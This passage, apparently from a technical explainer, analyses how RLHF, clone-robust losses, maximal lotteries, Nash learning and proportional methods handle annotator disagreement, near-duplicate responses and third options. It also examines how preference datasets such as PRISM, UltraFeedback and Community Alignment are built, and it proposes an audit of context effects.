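Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on text. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and to simulate three types of annotator who disagreed about these topics. They made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. One drew evenly on the three topics, and the other added a fourth, restaurants, which nearly duplicates food.

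The experiment used small neural networks trained on embeddings of the descriptions, with results averaged over 20 runs. Networks trained with the standard loss gave romance the highest reward without the extra topic, and art the highest reward with it. Networks trained with the weighted loss gave each topic roughly the same reward on both datasets.

The Borda result predicts this. If the simulated annotators always followed their instructions, romance would win 53% of its comparisons in the first dataset and art would win 50%. Art usually beats food and romance usually loses to food, so adding restaurants would raise art to 55% and lower romance to 50%.

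The experiment shows that the weights can work on text even when each response appears in only one comparison, a case the theory doesn't cover. But it used one prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers chose the annotator types and the duplicated topic. They say that it doesn't indicate how often near-copies cause problems in practice, and that a model asked simply to describe Paris might write more balanced answers.

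### Who chooses the distance?

The weights depend on the embedding, the measure of distance and the space *S*. Suppose an embedding places the three bear stories at the corners in the table. If A is at the corner with a weight of 0.25, the weighted fit ranks B first. If B or C is there instead, the fit ranks C first. A developer can therefore change the winner by changing the embedding, even though the annotators are the same.

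The choice of space is also open. For their main result, Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in the embedding space and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points. They acknowledge that many points in such a cube may not correspond to a reasonable answer. Romance also stayed first in both datasets when they used a narrower space around the observed responses, which is reassuring for that example.

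Embedding distance can also fail to reflect what annotators care about. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are nearly the same text, but one may be safe and the other dangerous. The theorem allows for this if value changes very quickly with distance, but the guaranteed ε may then be too small to be useful. Two answers that make the same point in different styles, on the other hand, may be far apart, and the method would count both almost in full.

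### When everyone prefers one near-copy to another

A method that is robust to clones can still place a response below one that every voter likes less, and this mistake is more likely when the two are near-copies. In their work on enforcing conditions through the loss, Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two responses that are almost at the same point. All voters prefer the same one of the two but disagree about every other pair, and training on the disputed pairs leaves the preferred response slightly below its near-copy.

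This violates Pareto optimality. A clone-robust method may violate it too, since it only has to give the two responses nearly equal scores. The weights in the clone-robust loss could worsen the problem, because they reduce the influence of comparisons between near-copies. A developer who wants the safer of two similar wordings to score higher therefore needs more than clone independence.

Under idealised assumptions, Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy of balancing the comparisons also protects unanimous preferences between near-copies that nobody has labelled. This is because a linear voter's choice depends only on the direction of the difference between two responses. But their result doesn't establish clone independence. A dataset could need both balancing and the clone-robust method, since balancing corrects for an uneven mix of differences and the clone-robust method corrects for crowded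 responses.

### Choosing a distribution instead of a winner

All these methods give each response a score, so when majority preferences form a cycle, the scores must go against at least one of them. A maximal lottery avoids this by assigning probabilities to the responses instead. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn later developed it.

Let $M(y,z)$ be the number of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the number who prefer $z$ to $y$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $q$,

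$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0.$$

In other words, if we draw one response from each lottery, the response from $p$ has on average at least as many supporters as the one from $q$. The same probabilities are an optimal strategy for a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which two players each pick a response and the winner collects the majority margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, $p$ always picks it.

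In the 23-annotator profile, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The lottery gives each story a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. Against A, the lottery draws B with probability 7/11 and loses by 1 vote, or draws C with probability 1/11 and wins by 7 votes, so its average margin is zero. The average is also zero against B and C.

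The three Borda scores tie at exactly these shares. If a model wrote the stories in these proportions, a reward model fitted to its output would give all three the same score, and tuning would not favour any of them. Repeated rounds of training, which otherwise cycle, would therefore leave the lottery's proportions unchanged.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to a language model. It uses predicted comparisons directly instead of first reducing them to scores, and looks for the policy (the model's distribution over responses) with the best win rate against its toughest opponent:

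$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In practice, training pits the model against versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues note that the solution is the maximal lottery when there is one prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

They also report an argument for Nash learning that doesn't rely on independence. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and η measures how strongly a difference in value affects their choices. When η is large, the highest achievable average value to annotators is at most about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves, and no method that sees only one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee a better ratio. For standard RLHF without the drift penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η and may grow as fast as η².

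### The colour experiment

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The researchers asked the model to name its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from the five-person colour example, in which a majority ranks blue first but red wins the Borda count. They trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation, a method related to Nash learning.

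With only red and blue available, the RLHF model and the self-play model both chose blue almost every time. After the researchers added green, the RLHF model switched to red almost every time, while the self-play model kept choosing blue. In another test, where three people's preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model chose each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model always chose green.

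The researchers conclude that maximal lottery methods satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, but their experiment is too easy a test to support this. Blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green, so Copeland and ranked pairs would also have kept blue as the winner. Green is directly below red in all five rankings, which makes it a clone of red in Tideman's sense, so the experiment only tested a case that clone independence already covers.

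The two methods also had different inputs, since self-play used a table of win rates calculated from the dataset and RLHF used a trained reward model. The experiment compares the two methods' objectives, but doesn't show how well Nash learning performs when its learned preference model has errors. The paper mentions earlier comparisons of Nash learning and RLHF on other tasks, but its own test of independence uses a single question with one-word answers.

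### Does the lottery ignore third options?

The 23-annotator profile shows that it doesn't. When the model writes only A and B, A wins by 12 to 11 and the lottery picks A with certainty. When the model also writes C, A's probability falls to 3/11 and B's rises to 7/11. B is now more than twice as likely as A, although no annotator has changed their preference between the two stories.

The paper's own example, in which three people's preferences over three colours form a cycle, leads to the same conclusion. Removing any colour leaves two, and one beats the other by 2 to 1. The lottery would then give the winner all the probability, instead of the third it has when all three colours are available.

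A change in annotators' opinions can have the same effect as a change in the set of stories. If the nine annotators who rank the stories BCA switch to BAC, A beats both other stories and the lottery gives it all the probability. All nine still rank B above A, so the lottery violates the definition of independence in the main text of *Jackpot!*.

Its appendix describes a different condition, from work by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, which does hold. This condition concerns how society compares whole lotteries, and it says that whether one lottery over A and B beats another depends only on annotators' preferences between those two stories. But the collective preference can be cyclic, as it is for the lotteries that pick A, B or C with certainty. The condition therefore doesn't fix the probabilities of A and B within the winning lottery when C is available.

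Two weaker forms of consistency between candidate sets also hold:

- Removing responses that have zero probability leaves the lottery maximal. It did at least as well as every lottery on the larger set, and these include all the lotteries on the smaller one.
- Replacing a response with a group of clones doesn't change the probabilities of the others, provided that the original lottery is the only maximal one. This is part of composition consistency. If the model writes an exact copy of B, the two versions share B's 7/11, while A keeps 3/11 and C keeps 1/11. If more annotators prefer one version, it gets the whole 7/11.

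Near-copies are less safe because, as Halpern and colleagues warn, they can affect the lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose a population is evenly split between A and B, and the lottery gives each a probability of one half. A near-copy of B is then added that ties with B but beats A with 50.1% of the vote. A's probability then falls to zero, because any lottery that includes A loses to the copy. Such a jump requires an exact or near tie, but sampled responses of similar quality may well be nearly tied.

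The penalty for drifting from the starting model also weakens the protection. With a penalty of strength τ, each response's probability in Nash learning is proportional to its probability in the starting model times $e^{v/\tau}$, where $v$ is its win rate against the trained model. If A and B start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, A ends up with a probability of 55%. If the starting model also writes an exact copy of B and all three responses start out equally likely, A ends up with only 38%. The copy makes B's answer more common at the start, and the penalty preserves part of that advantage.

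Another drawback of the lottery is that an annotator can lower a story's probability by ranking it higher. Suppose one of the two CBA annotators decides that A is better than B and switches to CAB. A's lead over B grows from 1 vote to 3. The new probabilities are 3/13 for A, 7/13 for B and 3/13 for C, so A falls from 27% to 23%. Kim and colleagues list this failure of monotonicity as a weakness that maximal lotteries have and the Borda rule lacks. Users who ask the same question may also get different answers, because the model chooses at random when the annotators' combined preferences form a cycle, and developers would have to accept this.

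### Answers in proportion to their support

Kim and colleagues object to both RLHF and Nash learning because they let a bare majority determine the outcome. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, both methods always choose the first, apart from the effect of the drift penalty. A small shift in opinion then completely reverses the model's behaviour. They want each response's probability to reflect the share of annotators who like it best.

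The simplest way to do this is to pick an annotator at random and choose that person's favourite response. In the 23-annotator profile, A would be chosen with probability 8/23, B with 9/23 and C with 6/23. Clones would only split their own supporters, and adding a response could never raise the probability of another. But pairwise comparisons don't show how many annotators rank each response first, so a developer can't apply this method to ordinary preference data.

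Kim and colleagues use an upper bound instead. If only 8 of 23 annotators prefer A to C, at most 8 can rank A first. For each response $y$, they take its lowest win rate against any other response,

$$u(y) = \min_{z \ne y} P(y \succ z),$$

and make the response's probability proportional to $u(y)$. The bounds are 8/23 for A, 11/23 for B and 10/23 for C, which give probabilities of 8/29, 11/29 and 10/29. Every response is guaranteed at least 23/29, or about 79%, of the probability that its first-place support would justify.

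The table compares how each method handles the 23-annotator profile when C joins the set, and then when the model also writes an exact copy of B. The Bradley-Terry row assumes that all responses are equally common, and the weighted row assumes that the three stories are equally far apart. Percentages for B include its copy.

| Method | A and B only | C added | C and a copy of B added |
|---|---|---|---|
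| Bradley-Terry reward | A, B | C, B, A | B, C, A |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry reward | A, B | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Maximal lottery | A 100% | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% | No change |
| Proportional to the upper bounds | A 52%, B 48% | A 28%, B 38%, C 34% | A 20%, B 55%, C 25% |
| Random annotator's favourite | A 52%, B 48% | A 35%, B 39%, C 26% | No change |

Every method ranks A above B when they are the only two responses, and below B when C is added. The proportional method changes less than the lottery, since B gains no probability when C is added. But the proportional method isn't clone independent. Each copy has almost the same upper bound as its original, so B's answer gains 17 percentage points when it appears twice. If everyone preferred the original to the copy, the copy's upper bound would be zero and the copy would have no effect.

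The method limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If a share $w$ of annotators rank a response first, they can't raise its probability above $(1+w)/2$ by lying. The method isn't Condorcet consistent, and no method can be while also guaranteeing proportional support. Kim and colleagues offer a setting, β, that gradually shifts the method from proportional probabilities towards always choosing the response with the highest bound, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

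They tested this trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning won about 78% and 77% of comparisons with a randomly picked film, but both gave some people's favourites zero probability. The proportional method won only 60%, but gave every film at least 49% of the probability its support justified. As β increased, the win rate rose to RLHF's 78% and the guaranteed share fell to zero.

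The method has also been tested at a larger scale than the other remedies. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a dataset of 52,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 in place of human annotators. When the simulated groups preferred different styles, the proportional method gave every group at least 50% of its due share, compared with 38% for DPO, and the win rates were almost the same. When the groups differed in expertise, the figures were only 14% for the proportional method and 13% for DPO. The researchers call these results initial evidence that the method scales. The experiments did not test whether it resists copies or changes in the candidate set.

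### Asking for ratings

Ratings could remove the dependence on other responses. Suppose annotators score each response from 0 to 10, and a reward model that can give each response any score minimises the squared error. The best score for a response is then its average rating, which doesn't depend on which other responses the model wrote or how often it wrote them. Adding C or a copy of B therefore can't change the order of A and B. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which covers rules that use only rankings.

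The protection holds only if annotators would give a response the same rating whatever else they saw. People often use a scale to spread out the options in front of them. Suppose the 12 annotators who rank the stories ABC and the 11 who rank them BCA each give 10 to their favourite and 0 to their least favourite. When they see only A and B, A averages 5.2 and B averages 4.8. When C is added, the ABC annotators no longer need to give B the lowest score. Raising it from 0 to 1 is enough for B to overtake A, and raising it to 5 brings B's average to 7.4.

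Annotators who space their ratings evenly from best to worst reproduce the Borda count exactly. A developer can discourage this by defining each score in writing and showing one response at a time. Annotators may still remember the previous response, but the other candidates in the current set can no longer directly affect how they rate.

Ratings also let strong preferences outweigh a majority. If 12 annotators rate A at 6 and B at 5, and 11 rate A at 2 and B at 9, B wins easily. That may be the right result if B's supporters have more at stake, but it also means annotators can gain influence by exaggerating. None of the papers on clones, lotteries or proportional methods compares ratings with rankings when the candidate set changes, so they offer no evidence on how large these effects are in practice.

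When data are sparse, ratings can also misrank responses because some annotators are stricter than others. Suppose a strict annotator would give A 6 and B 5, and a generous one would give A 8 and B 7. Both prefer A, but if the strict annotator rates only A and the generous one rates only B, B leads by 7 to 6. In a direct comparison, the same annotator judges both responses, so strictness cancels out. The developer could try to correct the ratings by subtracting each annotator's average, but that average depends on which other responses the annotator saw.

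## How the violations enter preference datasets

Developers often choose a loss for a preference dataset that someone else has already built. The dataset's builders choose which models write the responses, how many responses are shown together, how many people judge each set, what those people report, and which pairs go into training. Each of these choices can make the order of two responses depend on other responses.

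### What the datasets record

For each InstructGPT prompt, one contractor ranked four to nine responses, and OpenAI trained on every pair of those responses. UltraFeedback, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues released in 2023, used GPT-4 instead of contractors. A pool of models supplied four responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them together.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people to write their own prompts and rate the responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same 2023 data to study personalised models.

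In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in five countries. For each choice, an annotator picks a favourite from four responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series in which several annotators independently rate two responses on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.

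| Dataset | Who writes the responses | Shown together | Judges per set | What each judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly one fine-tuned model | 4 to 9 | 1 | A ranking |
| UltraFeedback | A pool of models | 4 | GPT-4 | Scores |
| PRISM, opening turn | Up to 4 of 21 models | Up to 4 | 1 | A score for each |
| PRISM, later turns | The participant's top-rated model | 2 | 1 | A score for each |
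| HelpSteer series | NVIDIA's Nemotron models | 2 | 3 to 5 | Ratings on several qualities |
| Community Alignment | Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | A favourite |

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) uses a coarser scale. Experts see several models' responses side by side and label each one great, acceptable or unacceptable. Any four responses must include at least two with the same label, so the dataset records no order for some pairs.

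### Where the responses come from

In PRISM, technical faults affect which responses annotators compare, because the software drops any model that fails or takes more than 30 seconds to answer. PRISM contains 68,371 responses from 27,172 turns in 8,011 conversations. If every later turn had two responses, the opening turns had about 3.75 on average instead of four, so up to a quarter of the opening sets were incomplete.

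The opening set also affects the rest of the conversation, because the model with the highest score writes both responses in each later turn. If the model behind story C responds in time and scores highest, the participant sees no more responses from the models behind A and B. If it times out, one of those models may write the remaining responses.

Community Alignment uses a different method, which Zhang and colleagues call negatively correlated sampling. They ask one model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values, so each response makes another of the same kind less likely. In the opening turn, the model writes three responses this way and a fourth from an ordinary prompt.

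Negatively correlated sampling addresses the lack of variety in ordinary samples. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 models everyday questions and used GPT-4o to classify the values in the answers. Averaged over the models, 15% of sets of four ordinary samples contained an answer that reflected traditional values, compared with 60% of sets produced by negatively correlated sampling.

This is a large change in the comparison distribution. If traditional answers were equally likely on every prompt, a 15% chance of at least one among four responses would put their share of ordinary samples at about 4%. Under the new method, 60% of the sets of four contain at least one, so their share is at least 15%. In the 23-annotator profile, the learned order of A and B reverses when C's share passes 9%, so a change of this size could easily reverse a learned order.

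The Borda result also no longer applies exactly, because the responses aren't drawn independently. A traditional answer is mostly compared with answers of other kinds, and those are compared with a different mix of answers.

Still, the extra variety helps in training. Zhang and colleagues had a GPT-4o judge label responses to PRISM's prompts according to one value at a time, then trained models on the labels. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO for traditional values beat its original version 49% of the time when the training responses were ordinary samples from one model, 56% when they were PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and 81% when they were negatively correlated samples. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from each set but doesn't show what people think of the trained models.

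A rule can satisfy independence of infeasible alternatives and serve people badly. If nobody samples a traditional answer, the condition requires that the result not depend on whether annotators would have preferred one.

### How many people judge each set

When only one person judges each set of responses, the dataset contains a single entry from that set's profile, the list of judgments from the whole population. This is true for InstructGPT and PRISM, and for Anthropic's older Helpful and Harmless dataset, which also doesn't identify its annotators. A developer therefore can't calculate what Borda, Copeland or any other voting rule would have chosen for the population.

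Zhang and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which several annotators judge the same prompt. This seems to conflict with HelpSteer, where three to five people rated each response. But Community Alignment has more judges per prompt and more responses per set, which makes it more useful for studying how a third response affects the choice between two others.

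Recording only each annotator's favourite response reveals only part of the profile. If the 23 annotators had each picked only a favourite bear story, a developer could apply plurality but couldn't tell that a majority prefers A to B. The political statements that Nasipuri and colleagues used to test linear rewards are more informative, because five people ranked the same four statements.

Collecting several judgments from each annotator can partly make up for having few annotators per set. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the population's mix of views in some linear models. This only works if the dataset records which labels came from the same annotator.

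### Turning one choice into three pairs

When an annotator picks a favourite among four responses, the choice doesn't rank the other three. For their DPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues turned each choice into three pairs, with the chosen response preferred to each rejected one. Xu and colleagues, whose theorem shows how vote splitting distorts a softmax fit, suggested that converting choices into pairs might give more robust results. They didn't test this, and they warned that the conversion could have other flaws.

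Suppose a set contains one concise response and three informative ones. Of 300 annotators, 90 choose the concise response and 70 choose each informative one, so 30% favour a concise response and 70% an informative one. Assume also that everyone who chooses an informative response prefers all three to the concise one. The table shows what the dataset records about the concise response and one informative response, X.

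| The annotator's choice | Annotators | Pair recorded after conversion | Pair from a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 90 | Concise beats X | Concise beats X |
| X | 70 | X beats concise | X beats concise |
| Another informative response | 140 | None | X beats concise |

After conversion, the concise response wins 90 of the 160 recorded pairs, or 56%. If the same people rank all four responses and the developer converts the rankings, the concise response wins 90 of 300, or 30%. The difference comes entirely from the 140 annotators who prefer X to the concise response but could not record that preference.

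Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the converted choices puts the concise response ahead by ln(9/7), or about 0.25, the same lead the softmax loss would have given it. In general, if shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of annotators choose responses $i$ and $j$ from a fixed set, response $i$ wins $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ of the recorded pairs between them. Scores of $\ln p_i$ and $\ln p_j$ fit these win rates exactly, so the conversion reproduces the plurality ranking.

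The threshold in Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't move either. Take sets of $K$ responses that contain both types, and let $\bar{k}$ be the average number of the popular type. An annotator who favours the popular type records a win over each response of the other type, or $K-\bar{k}$ wins on average. An annotator who favours the other type records $\bar{k}$ losses. If a share $p$ favours the popular type, it wins more pairs than it loses when

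$$p(K-\bar{k}) > (1-p)\bar{k}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \bar{k}/K.$$

The right-hand side is the same threshold, $F$, as for the softmax. Conversion therefore corrects the bias only if the developer collects the missing comparisons.

With β at 10, tuning on the converted choices would multiply the odds of the concise response over X by about 12, whereas tuning on the full rankings would multiply the odds of X over the concise response by about 4,800.

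Annotators could supply the missing comparisons without giving full rankings. In this example, they would only need to mark the worst response as well as the best. Everyone who chose an informative response would mark the concise one as worst, so the developer would know how all 300 people order the concise response and X. With four responses, marking the best and the worst gives the order of five of the six pairs. A developer could also assign each annotator a pair at random, without asking for a favourite first. Reweighting the existing 160 pairs can't replace collecting these comparisons unless the developer assumes something about what the other 140 people would have said.

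### Keeping only some of the pairs

Many developers train on one pair per prompt even when they have scores for several responses. For example, Hugging Face trained its Zephyr model on pairs from UltraFeedback, each matching the highest-scoring response with one of the other three, chosen at random.

If annotators disagree, this filter does not remove the bias in the last example. It would keep one random pair of the three converted from each choice, so all the counts would fall to a third and the concise response would still win 56% of its recorded pairs against X.

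Keeping only the best and worst responses from each person's ranking gives the right answer in that example, because the concise response wins 30% of its pairs. But this filter can fail badly elsewhere. In the earlier profile, 12 annotators rank the bear stories ABC and 11 rank them BCA. If the model writes only A and B, everyone contributes that pair, and A wins by 12 to 11. If it also writes C, the first group contributes A over C and the second contributes B over A, so B beats A by 11 to 0 in the dataset. The first group still prefers A to B, but the filter discards that preference because they rank C last.

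In the profile of 23 annotators, the same filter reverses all three majorities. After filtering, B beats A 9 to 4, C beats B 4 to 0, and A beats C 4 to 2. The Bradley-Terry fit happens to give the same order, C, B, A, as when all pairs count equally, but a developer who used majority labels would get every pair wrong.

When one reward model or AI judge scores all the responses, its scores can't produce these reversals, but the third response still determines which comparison the dataset contains. If A scores 7 and B scores 6, adding a response that scores 2 produces a pair in which A beats the new response. Adding one that scores 9 instead produces a pair in which the new response beats B, so neither dataset compares A with B. The two responses in each remaining pair also tend to differ greatly in quality, so the model may learn little about close decisions from them.

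Developers can also choose pairs to reduce the number of labels they need. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested several methods on 100 simulated items. The best one, based on Swiss chess tournaments, uses the results after each round to pair items whose next comparison has the least predictable outcome. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and Bradley-Terry scores fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better.

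Each simulated item had a single true value, so the test contained no real disagreement. When annotators want different things, this kind of matching gives a third response, C, another way to affect A's fitted score. A's result against C affects which opponent A meets next, and the score may depend on that opponent.

### Responses from an updated model

Developers often collect new comparisons after each round of tuning, using responses from the latest model. The comparison distribution then depends on the results of earlier rounds. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this feedback in identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited data, IPO gives each response the probability

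$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta\,\text{Borda}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model that the penalty for drifting keeps the new model close to.

Sampling can have a large effect on the ranking even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Chen and colleagues prove that for some such preferences, a suitable sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last. The order stays the same under every distribution if preferences are strongly transitive, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a majority at least as large as in either of those comparisons. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model meet this condition.

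Over several rounds, two settings matter most. One is λ, the share of responses that come from the latest model instead of a fixed source. The other is α, which measures how far the reference model follows the latest model. When α is 0, the reference never changes, and when α is 1, it is always the model from the previous round.

If three responses form a symmetrical cycle in which each beats the next with probability $1/2 + a$, Chen and colleagues show that the model's probabilities keep oscillating when

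$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

Suppose each majority is two thirds, so $a$ is 1/6, and all responses come from the latest model. Oscillation then starts when β exceeds about 10.4 with a fixed reference, or about 4.5 with α at 0.9. Taking half the responses from a fixed source raises the 4.5 threshold to about 9.1.

If the preferences contain no cycle, the model can instead lose variety. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the model starts by writing them equally often, and β is 10. One round of IPO raises A's probability to 73%. If the reference stays fixed, A remains at 73%. If the reference is always the previous model, A reaches 88% in the second round and 99.3% in the fifth, although the annotators are still split 60 to 40. By then the model almost never writes B, so new candidate sets consist almost entirely of versions of A.

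Sampling from a varied fixed source doesn't prevent this collapse when α is 1, because the leading response's advantage still builds up from round to round. Keeping a fixed reference model preserves more variety. Chen and colleagues find similar behaviour for DPO.

Their experiments confirm the pattern on 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, all built from human ratings in HelpSteer. For each pair of responses, they picked one rated quality at random and used the difference in ratings on that quality to set the probability that one response beats the other. A cycle can therefore arise because one pair is compared on correctness and the next on verbosity. The experiments test how training behaves when there is a cycle and don't measure how often annotators' overall preferences form one.

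### When a third response changes someone's mind

In all these examples, the annotators' opinions of A and B stay the same, but a third response can also change those opinions. The best-known case is the decoy effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982. When they added a third product that was clearly worse than the first of two products but not clearly worse than the second, more people chose the first. In preference annotation, a clumsy concise answer could make a good concise answer look better compared with an informative one.

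The effect may not carry over to text. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that it appeared when numbers described the products but generally not when people saw pictures or tried the products themselves. Reading two bear stories is more like trying a product than comparing prices and quality scores.

Another context effect occurs when people stretch a rating scale to fit the responses in front of them. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues report that scores lie closer together in later turns, when both responses come from one model and are more alike. If participants always used the whole scale, the gaps would not shrink. This suggests that they don't stretch it completely, though they may do so in part.

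The earlier study of language models' rankings found that AI judges can also change their preferences when a third response is added. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* lists inconsistent rankings by AI judges as a known difficulty of ranking more than two responses. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses in one prompt, so each response's score could depend on the other three.

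Changes in choice shares alone don't prove a context effect. In Xu and colleagues' Oppenheimer test, GPT-4 played the annotators, under instructions that asked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose an informative response about 70% of the time, both from pairs and from sets with three informative responses. The odds of the concise response against any one informative response therefore rose from 3 to 7 in the pairs to about 9 to 7 in the larger sets. This greatly violates the constant-ratio condition, but vote splitting among the informative responses explains it without any change in preferences.

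Dataset builders already guard against a related bias, in which people or models favour a response because of its position. The platform in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* shuffles the responses, and Zhang and colleagues ran their AI judge on both orders of each pair. Both measures change the order of the responses but not which responses are compared, so neither shows how a third response affects the choice between two others.

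### An audit with two fixed responses

To separate changes in opinion from effects of aggregation, a developer can hold two responses fixed and vary the others.

1. For each prompt, choose two responses, A and B. Prepare several versions of a third response, C, such as a near-copy of A, a worse version of A, and a good response of a different kind.
2. Assign annotators at random to see A and B alone or together with one version of C. Each annotator ranks everything on the screen, in shuffled order.
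3. Compare the share of annotators in each group who rank A above B. A difference beyond chance means that C changed people's opinions.
4. Take the rankings from a group that saw C. Fit one reward model to all the pairs and another to the pairs without C. The opinions of A and B are identical in both, so any systematic difference in their scores comes from aggregation.
5. Repeat the fit with C's comparisons counted more or less often, to test the effect of the comparison distribution. Train each version with several random seeds to measure ordinary variation between runs.

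Annotators have to rank the responses instead of just choosing a favourite, because C could otherwise split the vote and change the balance of choices between A and B.

Each group in the audit needs about 390 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Ten people per group on each of 39 prompts would give the same total, but this works only if C has a similar effect on most of the prompts. The audit costs much less for an AI judge, though the developer should run each set several times because the judge's answers may vary.

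Developers can do parts of the audit with existing data. To test aggregation, they can delete one of the political statements that five people ranked in full and refit the scores. But these rankings can't show whether the deleted statement influenced how people ranked the others.

An audit needs people to judge the same two responses in different sets. Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey in which 15,000 people each judged responses to 20 of 60 prompts. The roughly 5,000 people per prompt would be more than enough for an audit, but they all saw the same four responses and reported only a favourite. Community Alignment also has many people judge the same set of four.

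PRISM allows a rougher test for changes in opinion, using models instead of individual responses. Its opening sets combine different models, so a researcher can check whether the gap between two models' scores depends on which others were present. If all 21 models were equally likely to appear and every set was full, any two models would appear together in about 230 opening sets, but only about 24 of those would also include a particular third model. The researcher would therefore have to group the third models, for example into strong and weak ones, and the prompts would still differ from set to set.

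Future datasets could make such tests much easier by keeping a few more details:

- every response in the set, including those that filters removed, that arrived too late or that no pair includes
- the model, version, instructions and sampling settings behind each response, and the training round it came from
- the order on the screen and a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator
- the original ranking, scores or choice, with ties, before any conversion into pairs
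- the rule that selected the pairs, with the probability of selecting each one
- the time each judgment took, which Halpern and colleagues note can indicate how strongly someone prefers a response
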